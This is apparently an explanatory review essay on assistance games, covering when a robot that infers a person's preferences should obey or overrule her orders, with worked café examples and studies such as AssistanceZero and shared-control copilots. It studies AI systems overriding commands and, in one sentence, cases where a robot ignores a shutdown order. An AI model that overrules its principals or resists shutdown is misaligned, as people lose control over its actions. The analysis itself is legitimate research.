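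Giving the signal-reading robot a more accurate model of how people behave did not help. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring what people want. Their example has nine data points, which we can recast as nine customers in a café. Three prefer tea, six prefer coffee, and a third of each group orders water instead. The robot wrongly assumes that tea and coffee are equally popular. If it has an accurate model of how often each group orders water, it treats a water order as no evidence either way. If it wrongly believes that coffee lovers order water twice as often as they do, it correctly infers that a customer who orders water prefers coffee with probability 2/3. The second model predicts orders worse, but its error cancels out the robot's mistake about how popular the two drinks are.

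### When the person cannot get her message across

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue for signal-reading. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build either a wide shape or a tall one, and only the person knows which. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. To finish the wide shape, both remaining blocks must go at the side. The tall shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places a block, and then the robot places the last one.

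Suppose she wants the wide shape and the robot's prior probability for it is b. Her only correct move is to place a block at the side. But someone who wanted the tall shape would also make that move half the time, so an ordinary robot's belief in the wide shape rises only to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the same calculation as for the grass, where b was 1/2 and the answer was 2/3. If b is below 1/3, the result is below 1/2, so the robot still gives the tall shape the higher probability and puts its block on top. If she puts her own block on top instead, the robot puts the last one at the side. They therefore build the tall shape whatever she does in that step.

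The tea lover had a similar problem on the first day, when no order would get her tea. More reliable orders would have solved it, because a tea order from someone who never makes mistakes proves that she wants tea. They don't help the builder, because the formula for her case already assumes that she never makes a mistake. The ceiling remains because the same move is correct for both shapes.

The signal-reading robot gets past the ceiling by considering why someone who wanted the tall shape would choose one first move over the other. Both moves work equally well for building the tall shape, but a block on top rules out the wide shape, while a block at the side leaves an ordinary robot less sure and more likely to make a mistake. A person who wants the tall shape therefore has a reason to start on top. If the robot expects her to reason this way, it can take a block at the side to mean the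 wide shape, whatever its prior.

That reason can be very weak. Suppose b is 0.1, and each correctly placed block scores a point and each misplaced one loses a point. If the person imagines an ordinary robot with a noise level of 1, starting on top gains her about 0.2 points on average. At a noise level of 0.2, the gain is about 0.003 points. If the imagined robot never slips, she gains nothing, because it would finish the tall shape after either move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reach certainty by assuming the person is so rational that she acts on any advantage, however small.

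They prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result in tasks they call *action-separable*. In these tasks, each goal has an action that signals only that goal, and the signal can be given without losing any value, so the pair do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The block task is action-separable, but a task with more goals than actions cannot be, because a single step has too few actions to give each goal its own signal.

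Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that signal-reading makes a robot more responsive to the person even if its model of her is inaccurate. The block task bears out both papers. If one person in five wants the wide shape, and the robot knows this, they build the right shape this often:

| | Person signals | Person doesn't think about signalling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robot | 80% | 80% |
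| Signal-reading robot | 100% | 60% |

People who want the wide shape never get it from the ordinary robot but always get it from the signal-reading one, whether or not they mean to signal. However, half of the people who want the tall shape and don't think about signalling start at the side, so the signal-reading robot gives them the wrong shape. On average, signal-reading gives better results here only if more than half of people signal. The 70 per cent in the teaching data would be enough, but the experimenters had given those people a reason to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only in simulation, so they did not measure how many people would signal unprompted.

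A maximum likelihood robot would make the same moves as the signal-reading one in this task, because someone who wants the wide shape is twice as likely to place a block at the side as someone who wants the tall shape. It would exceed the ceiling by ignoring the prior, and people who want the tall shape but happen to start at the side would lose as much as they do with the signal-reading robot.

### Does inferring goals work in larger tasks?

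In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried a large assistance game, a model in which a person and a system share a goal that only the person knows. They set it in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubes. The person can see a plan of a house, while the assistant has to work out what to build by watching. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work, but only about 20,000 possible actions, so there can't be a separate action to signal each goal.

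AssistanceZero has a neural network that predicts which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. It then searches possible moves and scores each one by its average reward over the goals the person might have, much as the posterior mean robot does. The separate prediction step seems to matter. With a simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house, while the best assistant trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, built about 7 per cent.

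Laidlaw and colleagues also compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained roughly the way companies begin training chatbots. It first learned to predict what people do, then to imitate an expert helper. With a more realistic simulated person, the imitating assistant built 3 per cent of the house and reduced the person's work from 245 actions to 241. AssistanceZero built 26 per cent and reduced the person's work to 179 actions.

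Sixteen people then built a house alone, with each of the two assistants, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1, and the human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others like them.

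The comparison somewhat disadvantages the imitating assistant, which had only nine recorded sessions of expert help to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with a system trained on human ratings, as most chatbots are. The experiment shows that a system can infer complicated goals, but it does not measure how often the system obeys, because the assistant works alongside the person and never receives an order.

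An experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues casts doubt on noisy rationality as a description of people. They trained assistants with eight different simulated people, and the assistants trained with rational or noisily rational ones did worst. The best assistants were trained with simulated people who combined imitation of real players with some planning.

Language models can also infer goals, but unevenly. In a grid puzzle set by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, answering without extended reasoning, gave no speedup because their guesses about the goal kept changing, and so the helper kept changing direction. In household jobs, they gave speedups of 9.4 and 17.7 per cent. When 12 real people did the household jobs, Gemini 3 Flash sped them up by 23.4 per cent and a small model trained to track several goals by 19.7 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.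 Without that training, the small model's speedup was 2.6 per cent. These tasks have a limited range of goals, but *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) proposes a way to track goals that are open-ended, change over time and come up in conversation.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the person's preferences can change every round and the assistant sees only the person's actions and the resulting rewards. It gives efficient learning methods for both players that eventually earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share in every such game unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. This limit is for the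 hardest games. Houses are much more regular, so an assistant that sees the outline of a foundation can dig out the rest.

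## When is a robot with a wrong model of the person better off obeying?

With the right model of the person, the best inferring robot never does worse on average than an obedient one. With a wrong model, the autonomy advantage Δ can be negative, which Milli and colleagues call "rebellion regret". The robot might misjudge how error-prone the person is, leave out something she cares about, miss a change in what she wants, or assume she considered options she never noticed. Some of these errors are harmless, but others leave her worse off than literal obedience would.

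### The wrong noise level

Theorem 5 says that a maximum likelihood robot takes the same actions whatever noise level it assumes. Suppose the traveller's weights are (2, 1) and her noise level is 2, so she orders the fast train 73 per cent of the time. Weights of (1, 0.5) with a noise level of 1 give the same probability, because only the ratio θ/β affects her orders. A robot that wrongly assumes a noise level of 1 will therefore estimate weights half as large as the true ones. The fast train still comes out ahead, since multiplying every weight by the same positive number never changes which action is best. (The scaling is exact only while the estimate stays below the cap on the size of the weights.)

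A robot that uses a prior lacks this protection, because the noise level it assumes determines how much weight it gives an order relative to the prior. In the café where nine in ten customers prefer coffee, a new customer orders tea. If the robot correctly believes that orders are right 80 per cent of the time, it brings her coffee. If it believes that orders are right 95 per cent of the time, it treats her order as 19 to 1 evidence for tea, the odds of coffee against tea drop from 9:1 to 9:19, and it brings tea.

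Overrating the customers in this way makes the robot obey everybody on the first day. It gives up the ten-point gain from using the prior but does no worse than an obedient robot. Underrating them loses only five points, but it leaves the robot worse off than an obedient one. If orders are right 95 per cent of the time and the robot believes they are right 80 per cent of the time, it brings everybody coffee and is right only 90 per cent of the time. A designer who mainly wants to avoid doing worse than obedience should therefore overrate the customers here rather than underrate them.

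Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that the result about maximum likelihood extends to tasks with many steps. However, the size of the weights matters if the robot must compare them with something else, such as a fixed penalty for interrupting her. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study a learner whose score includes a bonus for varied behaviour. Assuming the wrong noise level still only rescales the inferred reward, but the rescaling now changes how much reward the learner gives up for variety. Their bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so an assumption that is off by 10 per cent causes little loss.

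Theorem 5 also assumes that the noise level stays constant. Suppose a person's orders are right 95 per cent of the time in the morning and 60 per cent in the afternoon. A morning order should multiply the odds by 19 and an afternoon order by only 1.5, so one morning order outweighs seven afternoon ones. A robot that counts all orders equally would follow two afternoon orders over one conflicting morning order.

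### Missing and extra features

Suppose a person wants coffee on cold days and tea on hot ones, hot and cold days are equally common, and her orders are right 80 per cent of the time. The robot doesn't take the weather into account, and each day it brings whichever drink she has ordered more often. It sees about as many orders for tea as for coffee, and her past orders don't help it predict today's weather, so its obedience rate falls towards one half. It is right 80 per cent of the time when it obeys but only 20 per cent of the time when it overrules her, so the value it earns falls towards 0.5. A literally obedient robot would earn 0.8.

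The table compares this robot with two others serving a person who always wants coffee. One has the correct model. The other has an unnecessary feature, because it keeps separate counts for hot and cold days although the weather doesn't affect what she wants.

| Day | Δ, correct model | Δ, extra feature | Δ, missing feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.096 | 0.024 | −0.150 |
| 5 | 0.142 | 0.069 | −0.188 |
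| 21 | 0.199 | 0.184 | −0.247 |
| Eventually | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

On day 5, the robot with the correct model obeys 81 per cent of the time, the one with the extra feature 90 per cent, and the one with the missing feature 69 per cent. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the number of features in their simulation. Robots with irrelevant features were more obedient than with the true model and still approached the maximum Δ, because their estimates converged on the true preferences. Robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and Δ could be negative. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features.

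A robot whose model is missing a feature can still do better than an obedient one if it is wrong less often than the person is. If nine days in ten are cold, the robot that ignores the weather settles on coffee and is right 90 per cent of the time, while she is right 80 per cent of the time. With two drinks, it does worse than an obedient robot in the long run only if more than one day in five has the less common weather.

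Extra features also slow the robot's learning. If it kept a separate count for every combination of weather and weekday, it would have fourteen counts and would wait about six weeks for its third order on a hot Tuesday. Until then, it would obey her on hot Tuesdays.

Extra features can do lasting harm if they coincide with what the person cares about while the robot is learning. Suppose the café opens its terrace whenever it is hot. A robot that tracks both the temperature and the terrace can't tell which of them makes her order tea, so if the terrace stays open into a cold October, it may still bring her tea. Milli and colleagues drew every feature independently in every round, so no such coincidence could last in their simulation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses the problem for AI systems trained on people's approval. If the training data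 reward an irrelevant feature that stops coinciding with real quality after release, further optimisation can make the outputs less acceptable to people.

The weather example involves what *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but that the learner cannot observe. It includes facts known only to the person choosing, who that person is when a system pools data from many people, and some kinds of irrationality. A system that learns a single ranking from such data has to average over the hidden context somehow, as the robot does over hot and cold days. Ryan Carey has constructed cases in which errors in a robot's model lead it to ignore an order to shut down.

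### A person who changes her mind

Suppose a person orders coffee ten days in a row and then starts to prefer tea. When she first orders tea, the robot counts ten orders for coffee against one for tea and brings coffee. It overrules her first nine orders for tea and brings tea only on the tenth, when the counts are equal. If she orders coffee by mistake one day in five, she waits about 17 days on average for the robot to bring tea. The wait is longer if she consistently ordered coffee for longer. After a hundred coffee orders, the robot would overrule her first 99 orders for tea even if she made no mistakes.

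A similar lag occurs in shared autonomy, where a person steers a robot while an algorithm guesses her goal and helps her towards it. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, analysed a popular version by following the logarithm of each goal's probability. Each input adds to these numbers, and earlier inputs keep their full weight, so the algorithm's confidence in a goal grows without limit while she heads for it. If she then switches, she has to put in effort proportional to what she put into the first goal before the algorithm registers the change. The drinks robot works the same way, since each coffee order adds log 4 to the case for coffee and each tea order subtracts the same amount.

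Aronson and Short propose multiplying the old total by a number k between 0 and 1 before adding each new input. With k = 0.8, ten coffee orders give coffee a lead of about 4.5 orders, and more coffee orders could never push the lead above 5. The robot overrules her first two orders for tea and brings tea on the third. Setting k to 1 gives the original counting robot, while a robot with k = 0 counts only today's order, so it obeys.

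If she never changes her mind, forgetting makes the robot less accurate in the long run. With k = 0.8 and orders that are right 80 per cent of the time, the forgetting robot keeps bringing the wrong drink on about 2 per cent of days, however long it serves her, whereas the counting robot's error rate falls towards zero. Literal obedience would bring the wrong drink on 20 per cent of days, so some forgetting seems worthwhile in this example, in case she does change her mind. Aronson and Short left tests with users for later work.

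The same algorithm, hindsight optimisation, did poorly in a study in *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025). Twenty-six people used a keyboard to drive a simulated robot around obstacles to a target, with other possible targets as distractors. When someone drove through a distractor on the way to the real target, hindsight optimisation sometimes treated the distractor as the goal and kept the robot from leaving. People reached the target about as often with the algorithm as without help (94.2 against 94.6 per cent of trials), but they felt less in control, and only one of the 26 liked this method best. A separate component for avoiding obstacles caused some of the trouble by making the robot bounce in narrow passages.

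Nineteen participants preferred the study's own method, which helps little when its prediction of the goal is uncertain and more when the robot is close to a predicted goal or about to hit something. They completed 97.3 per cent of trials with it, but participants reported that it sometimes overrode their commands.

A fixed list of goals causes another problem, similar to that of a missing feature. Aronson and Short show that the algorithm takes only actions that are best for some weighting of the listed goals. In open space, it drives the robot into the region between those goals and keeps it there, whatever the person does. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) tries to relax these restrictions by using general-purpose AI models to infer goals, such as "open the oven", that can change while the system is helping.

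People's orders can also change while their goals stay the same, for example because they are still learning what the robot can do. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for learning from imperfect people mostly assume that people's behaviour follows a fixed pattern. A robot that assumes this gives a beginner's early mistakes as much weight as her later, better orders.

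### Options the person never considered

The traveller who ordered the 6.15 to Leeds hadn't noticed an earlier train she would have preferred. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she prefers to arrive later. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give a similar example of a shopper who sees only the peanuts in the flashy packet. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, larger packet infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

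Freedman and colleagues measured the damage by simulating people choosing routes across grids that contained lava. The robot saw one route and inferred how the person felt about lava and about the length of the journey, but it was sometimes wrong about which routes she could have chosen. The researchers compared its results with those of a robot that knew her real options. The median loss was zero for each type of error, which suggests that the error often didn't change what the robot did.

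The worst results came when the robot made two errors together. It thought the person could have taken the best route when she couldn't, and it didn't know about some of the routes she did have. The average loss was then 2.06 and the maximum 24.7, compared with 0.23 and 1.6 in the next worst category. Suppose the person dislikes lava and long journeys, but all her routes are long and cross lava, so she takes the least bad one. If every route the robot considers is shorter and crosses less lava, it will conclude that she likes both.

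Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards assuming that people have many options. This makes the worst combination less likely, and assuming extra options helped slightly on average when the person did have the best route available. But the robot in the peanut example goes wrong because it assumes too many options. The advice works better for people who know what is available than for people who overlook some of their options, and the second group stands to gain most from a robot that doesn't just obey.

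### A trial period of obedience

Milli and colleagues propose a test to help a robot find out whether its model lacks features. It has four steps:

1. Obey every order for a fixed number of rounds.
2. Take each of those orders separately, as if it were the first the robot had ever received, and work out what a maximum likelihood robot would have done.
3. Calculate how often that action matches the order.
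4. If the share is close to 1, start acting on inferred preferences. If not, keep obeying.

The test relies on the maximum likelihood robot following any first order that some set of preferences would make the best one. Nearly every order should qualify if the robot's model has all the features it needs, but many sensible orders won't if it has too few. The robot with one feature, which can follow only two orders in ten, will usually fail the test and stay obedient.

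In simulations with a ten-round trial, robots with missing features did better with the test than without it, and robots with no missing features did just as well once the trial was over. A finite trial doesn't affect the advantage a robot eventually reaches, and it is one simple way to mix obedience with inference. The test would be harder to interpret for a robot with a prior, because such a robot might refuse a first order even if its features were correct.

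Ten orders are too few to reveal a small gap in a robot's model. Suppose the model lacks a minor feature, so the robot would follow 90 per cent of first orders. Even if one mismatch is enough to keep the robot obedient, it has a 35 per cent chance of completing ten rounds without one. With thirty rounds, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. The test can also wrongly count against a correct model, for example when a person who cares only about sweetness orders a medium-sweet cup by mistake.

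More seriously, the test would pass the robot that ignores the weather. Some people prefer tea and others coffee, so a maximum likelihood robot obeys a first order for either and scores 100 per cent. Once it starts to infer preferences, it does 0.3 a day worse than an obedient robot. The test detects a missing feature only if the feature leads to orders that no preferences in the model could explain, and with two distinct drinks there are no such orders. For the same reason, it fails to detect a person who prefers tea but habitually taps coffee, the first item on the menu. It also misses any change of mind, because it checks each order separately and only during the trial.

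The robot might do better to check whether her orders, taken together, match what its model predicts. If it expects 80 per cent of them to be for the same drink but sees ten orders for each of two drinks in twenty days, it has good reason to doubt its model. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues developed a similar method for robot arms in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). The arm estimates how well any of its candidate goals explains what the person did, and learns less from her input if none does. An earlier version, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), reduced unintended learning in experiments but could not identify the feature missing from the robot's model.

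It is harder to decide what the robot should do when its model fits the person's orders poorly. Ten orders for tea and ten for coffee could come from someone whose preference depends on the weather, or from someone who orders at random. In the first case, the robot should obey her, because she knows something that it doesn't. In the second, her orders are worthless, and the robot would do better to rely on a good prior if it has one. A robot that doesn't record the weather can't tell the two people apart by their orders. Milli and colleagues choose to have the robot obey when the model fits badly. They suspect that the model is missing a feature, and if they are right, obeying does much less harm than disobeying.

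If the designer has listed the right feature as a candidate, the robot can ask the person about it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a method that detects which of the listed features a person's input has left unsettled and asks further questions about them. It could ask about the weather only if the weather were on the list.

### Does a nearly correct model give nearly correct preferences?

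No model of a person will be exactly right, and small errors in the model can lead to large errors in the inferred preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. When actions vary continuously, then for any data and any assumed model, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose preferences the robot gets badly wrong. The squared error in the inferred preference weights is more than half the largest possible.

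In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and she may prefer low or high numbers. She behaves just as the robot expects, except that if she strongly prefers low numbers, she is also drawn to a tiny interval around one particular number. If that number is high and is the only choice the robot sees, the robot will wrongly conclude that she prefers high numbers. The interval is so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly differs from the robot's model. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to fall exactly on the actions that the robot observes.

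Hong and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result. Suppose that as the weight on some feature rises, an option that has become less attractive to the person never becomes more attractive again. Under a precise version of this condition, called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the weights is at most proportional to the average gap between the model and her behaviour, so improving the model lowers the upper bound on the error. However, they also give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition.

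Hong and colleagues' experiments support the encouraging result. They recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player has to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the way these people actually played, the error in the inferred preferences fell steadily. However, the only thing to infer was the position of the landing pad, and there are fewer ways to get one number wrong than ten weights.

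Skalse and Abate object to measuring the error by the distance between weights. Multiplying every weight by a thousand produces a large distance without changing what the person wants. If the weights are all very small, reversing their signs reverses her preferences but produces only a small distance. Skalse and Abate instead compare how two sets of preferences rank possible ways of behaving. By this measure, they find that no model in which behaviour varies smoothly with preferences can guarantee that preferences are inferred accurately, even if the observed behaviour is only slightly wrong.

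For a robot that takes orders, this is less serious than it sounds. If a person has almost no preference between tea and coffee, a slight error in the robot's model can reverse its view of which she likes better. Under Skalse and Abate's measure, that is a complete reversal, but she loses almost nothing by getting the drink she likes slightly less.

Skalse and Abate's result about the discount rate, which is how much less a person values a reward for coming later, is more worrying. If a person values next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's, gaining 90 now and losing 100 next year cancel out. A robot that assumes this rate could add any number of such pairs to its account of her preferences and still predict the same behaviour. But if her true rate is 91 per cent, each pair leaves her 1 worse off, and enough of them can outweigh everything else she wants. They prove that even the slightest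 error in the discount rate can therefore lead to preferences almost unrelated to hers, and they prove the same for errors about how actions change the world. Neither error can arise in Milli and colleagues' repeated game, because each round stands alone, so the game leaves out two of the most dangerous errors. These are worst cases over all possible preferences, though, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the preferences a robot considers might avoid some of them.

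The 2026 result of Villin and colleagues is milder. They assume the person behaves as if she had preferences close to her real ones, perhaps because she is slightly mistaken about the task. As demonstrations accumulate, the learner's remaining loss is then at most roughly proportional to the loss her own mistake causes. More data doesn't remove this remaining loss. The bound also doesn't guarantee that the learner will do better than she does, and a robot that infers her preferences would have to do better to justify disobeying her.

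Systematic irrationality can cause larger errors. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, over-optimism and too much confidence in their control over events. Treating these people's errors as random noise could give worse estimates of their preferences than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. In many cases, a robot given the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed random noise.

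Chan and colleagues also found that a robot can learn more easily from a biased person than from a rational one, if it has the right model of the bias. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever she wanted, so her behaviour provided less than 1 per cent of the information needed to identify her preferences. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and her behaviour provided about half of the information needed.

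Designers rarely know how a real person is biased. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a system to infer reward directly from behaviour, using tasks where the designer already knows the reward, so that nobody has to specify how people err. Designers can also model people by imitating real behaviour instead of relying only on theory, as Laidlaw and colleagues did in Minecraft. Both approaches still depend on the person behaving like the people in the data. The café robot could learn from thousands of other customers how often people tap the wrong button, but if none of those records included the weather, it would still bring her coffee on hot days.

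## How does value change as a system is made more or less obedient?

Designers can build robots that fall between literal obedience and full inference. One robot could toss a weighted coin for each order to decide whether to obey or to act on its estimate of what the person wants. Another could overrule the person only when it is confident that she has made a mistake. If commands are quantities, such as steering angles, a third could average her command with the one it would have chosen. Two robots that disobey equally often can differ a good deal in value, because value also depends on which orders they disobey.

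### Which orders to overrule

On day 5 of the drinks example, where 80 per cent of the person's orders are right, the inferring robot overrules her when at least three of her four earlier orders differ from today's. It does this 18.6 per cent of the time, and its autonomy advantage Δ is 0.142.

Suppose the robot obeys with probability c and otherwise does what the inferring robot would do. Its refusal rate is then (1 − c) × 18.6 per cent and its gain is (1 − c) × 0.142, so both shrink in the same proportion. With c at about 0.55, the robot disobeys 8.3 per cent of the time and gains 0.064.

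A confidence threshold gets more value from the same number of refusals. Suppose the robot overrules her only if it is at least 90 per cent sure that she prefers the other drink. When all four earlier orders disagree with today's, the odds are 64:1 that today's order is a mistake, so it overrules her. When only three disagree, the odds are 4:1, or 80 per cent, so it obeys. This robot also disobeys 8.3 per cent of the time, but it gains 0.081.

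The threshold robot does better because some refusals are worth more than others. A refusal gains 1 if her order was a mistake and loses 1 if it wasn't, so a refusal at 64:1 gains 0.97 on average and one at 4:1 gains 0.60. The threshold robot drops only the refusals that gain less on average, while the coin-tossing robot drops some of each kind, so its refusals gain an average of 0.77.

The same reasoning gives the best robot for any obedience rate O. The designer ranks situations by how much the robot can expect to gain from disobeying, and has it disobey in those at the top of the list. This is what happens on day 5 as the robot works its way down:

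| Earlier orders (out of four) that must disagree with today's | O | Δ | Average gain from each added refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot never overrules | 100% | 0 | |
| 4 | 91.7% | 0.081 | 0.97 |
| 3 or more | 81.4% | 0.142 | 0.60 |
| 2 or more | 66.1% | 0.050 | −0.60 |
| 1 or more | 32.8% | −0.273 | −0.97 |
| Robot always overrules | 0% | −0.600 | −1.00 |

Value is highest for the inferring robot, which overrules her whenever she is more likely to be wrong than right. Less obedient robots lose value because they also overrule orders that are probably correct. The robot at the bottom of the table brings the right drink only when she orders the wrong one. The first few refusals add the most value, since the threshold robot gets 57 per cent of the full gain with 45 per cent of the refusals.

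With two drinks, ranking situations by confidence gives the same order as ranking them by expected gain. The rankings can differ when some mistakes are worse than others, as they did for the traveller choosing between the fast and slow trains, so the threshold should apply to expected gain.

A high confidence threshold can also make a robot nearly useless when the person's goal is hard to guess. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), people used a joystick to line up a robot's fork with one of three bites of food on a plate. A method that waited until it was confident which bite the person wanted gave help only 31 per cent of the time, and it took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its threshold.

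### When the robot's confidence is misplaced

A threshold depends on the robot's own estimate of how likely it is to be right, and this estimate can be badly wrong if its model is wrong. In the earlier example, a person wants coffee on cold days and tea on hot ones, but the robot ignores the weather. The table compares the three robots in this case and in the original one, with the same 90 per cent threshold and the same value of c.

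| | Right model, day 5 | Right model, day 21 | Weather missing, day 5 | Weather missing, day 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full inference | 0.142 | 0.199 | −0.188 | −0.247 |
| 90% threshold | 0.081 | 0.198 | −0.038 | −0.151 |
| Obeys at random (c ≈ 0.55) | 0.064 | 0.089 | −0.084 | −0.111 |

On day 5, the threshold protects her quite well, because four earlier orders rarely all disagree with today's by chance. But as orders accumulate, she has usually ordered one drink a few more times than the other, and the robot mistakes this difference for strong evidence of a fixed preference. Eventually it is more than 90 per cent sure which drink she prefers on nearly every day, so it overrules her as often as the inferring robot does and loses 0.3 a day.

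The coin-tossing robot's loss levels off at about 0.13 because the robot ignores its own estimate more than half the time, however confident it is. With the right model, though, it forgoes more than half of the eventual gain by doing this, while the threshold robot ends up losing nothing. A threshold therefore helps a robot that has too little evidence, and random obedience gives some crude protection to one that has misunderstood the person. The trial period that Milli and colleagues propose amounts to switching c from 1 to 0 once the robot passes their test.

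### Averaging two commands

Robots that a person steers often *blend* her command with their own:

output = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

The robot does exactly what the human commands when α is 0 and ignores her when α is 1. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) points out that handing control back and forth is a special case in which α is always either 0 or 1.

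Blending makes no sense for some choices. If the person orders coffee and the robot thinks she wants tea, the average is half coffee and half tea. Steering angles are easier to average, but the result can still be worse than either command. Suppose a robot wheelchair is heading for a post. The person steers one metre to the left of it and the robot steers one metre to the right, and either path would be safe. With equal weights, the chair goes straight into the post. If the chair needs half a metre of clearance from the centre of the post, it hits the post whenever α is between 0.25 and 0.75.

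Trautman (2015) argues in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* that no weighting of the person's and the robot's commands solves this problem. Roughly equal weights cause a collision, a large weight on the robot's command overrides the person's safe choice, and a large weight on the person's command leaves her without help. A useful assistant would notice that she was going left and look for a good path on the left.

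Trautman's proposed method considers several safe paths and chooses among them by safety, efficiency and agreement with the person. He proves that blending gives the same answer as this method when the person's likely paths and the robot's good paths each form a single cluster. If either set has several separate clusters, blending is in general no longer optimal. Trautman ran no experiments, but *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) describes simulations in which blending caused collisions even with a nearly perfect simulated user. The collisions happened because the user's and the robot's commands, which each avoided the obstacle, sometimes pointed to opposite sides of it.

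A short calculation shows when averaging is reasonable. Let u be the person's command, r the robot's and a the action taken, and suppose that the cost of a is

α(a − r)² + (1 − α)(a − u)²

The action with the lowest loss is the blend αr + (1 − α)u. So blending is right if the loss rises smoothly as the action moves away from each command. The post breaks this assumption because it puts an action with a very high loss between two good ones.

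Designers often let α rise with the robot's confidence about the person's goal, but that doesn't help here. In the wheelchair example, the simulations' "timid" rule, which raises α from 0 to 0.6 as confidence rises from 0.4 to 0.8, would steer into the post at any confidence above about 0.57. An "aggressive" rule, which gives the robot full control once its confidence reaches 0.4, would miss the post but take the person round the side she had not chosen.

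### A measured curve

*To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda, Sun and colleagues, 2023) provides an early experimental measurement of how success varies with the strength of a robot's corrections. The assistant, called a copilot, uses a diffusion model, a kind of neural network best known for generating images. Diffusion models learn to turn noisy data back into clean data, which in this case are an expert's actions. The researchers trained the model on successful demonstrations but hid the expert's goal, so it learned what good control looks like without learning where any particular pilot wants to go.

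At each moment, the copilot takes the pilot's command, adds random noise to it, and then removes the noise step by step. The result tends to look more like an expert's action. A setting called γ controls how much noise the copilot adds, as a share of the maximum. When γ is 0, the command passes through unchanged, and when it is 1, the noise erases the command and the copilot generates an expert-looking action of its own. In between, the copilot corrects the command while keeping some of the pilot's intent.

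Yoneda and colleagues tested the copilot with simulated pilots, all based on the same expert. In the Lunar Lander game, a "noisy" pilot chose a random action 30 per cent of the time, and a "laggy" one repeated its previous action 85 per cent of the time. In another task, where the pilot used a robot arm to push a block into one of two zones, both error rates were 60 per cent. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded. "Partial help" means a γ of 0.4 in Lunar Lander and 0.2 in block pushing.

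| Task and pilot | No help (γ = 0) | Partial help | Command erased (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, noisy | 21 | 68 | 29 |
| Lunar Lander, laggy | 21 | 75 | 26 |
| Lunar Lander, expert | 78 | 79 | 29 |
| Block pushing, noisy | 62 | 76 | 53 |
| Block pushing, laggy | 42 | 74 | 53 |
| Block pushing, expert | 99 | 95 | 51 |

Without help, the pilots' errors go uncorrected. With γ at 1, the copilot flies well but has no information about where the landing pad is, because only the pilot can see it. It also pushes the block competently, but picks the right zone about half the time. A moderate setting works because a little noise hides the clumsy movements in a pilot's commands, while it takes more to hide the general direction.

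The right-hand column is quite different from full inference in the drinks example. The copilot treats each command separately and never works out the pilot's goal, so it ignores the pilot when γ is 1. It resembles the café robot that brings a new customer the most popular drink whatever she orders. A system that also learned the goal from past commands might lose less at high settings.

The gains from partial help follow the pattern that Milli and colleagues' theorems would suggest. In Lunar Lander, the noisy pilot's success rate rose by 47 points and the expert's by one. In block pushing, where the expert was almost perfect, the copilot made the expert slightly worse. Success in Lunar Lander peaked at a γ setting of about 0.4 across a wide range of pilot error rates, which would help a designer who doesn't know how good the user will be.

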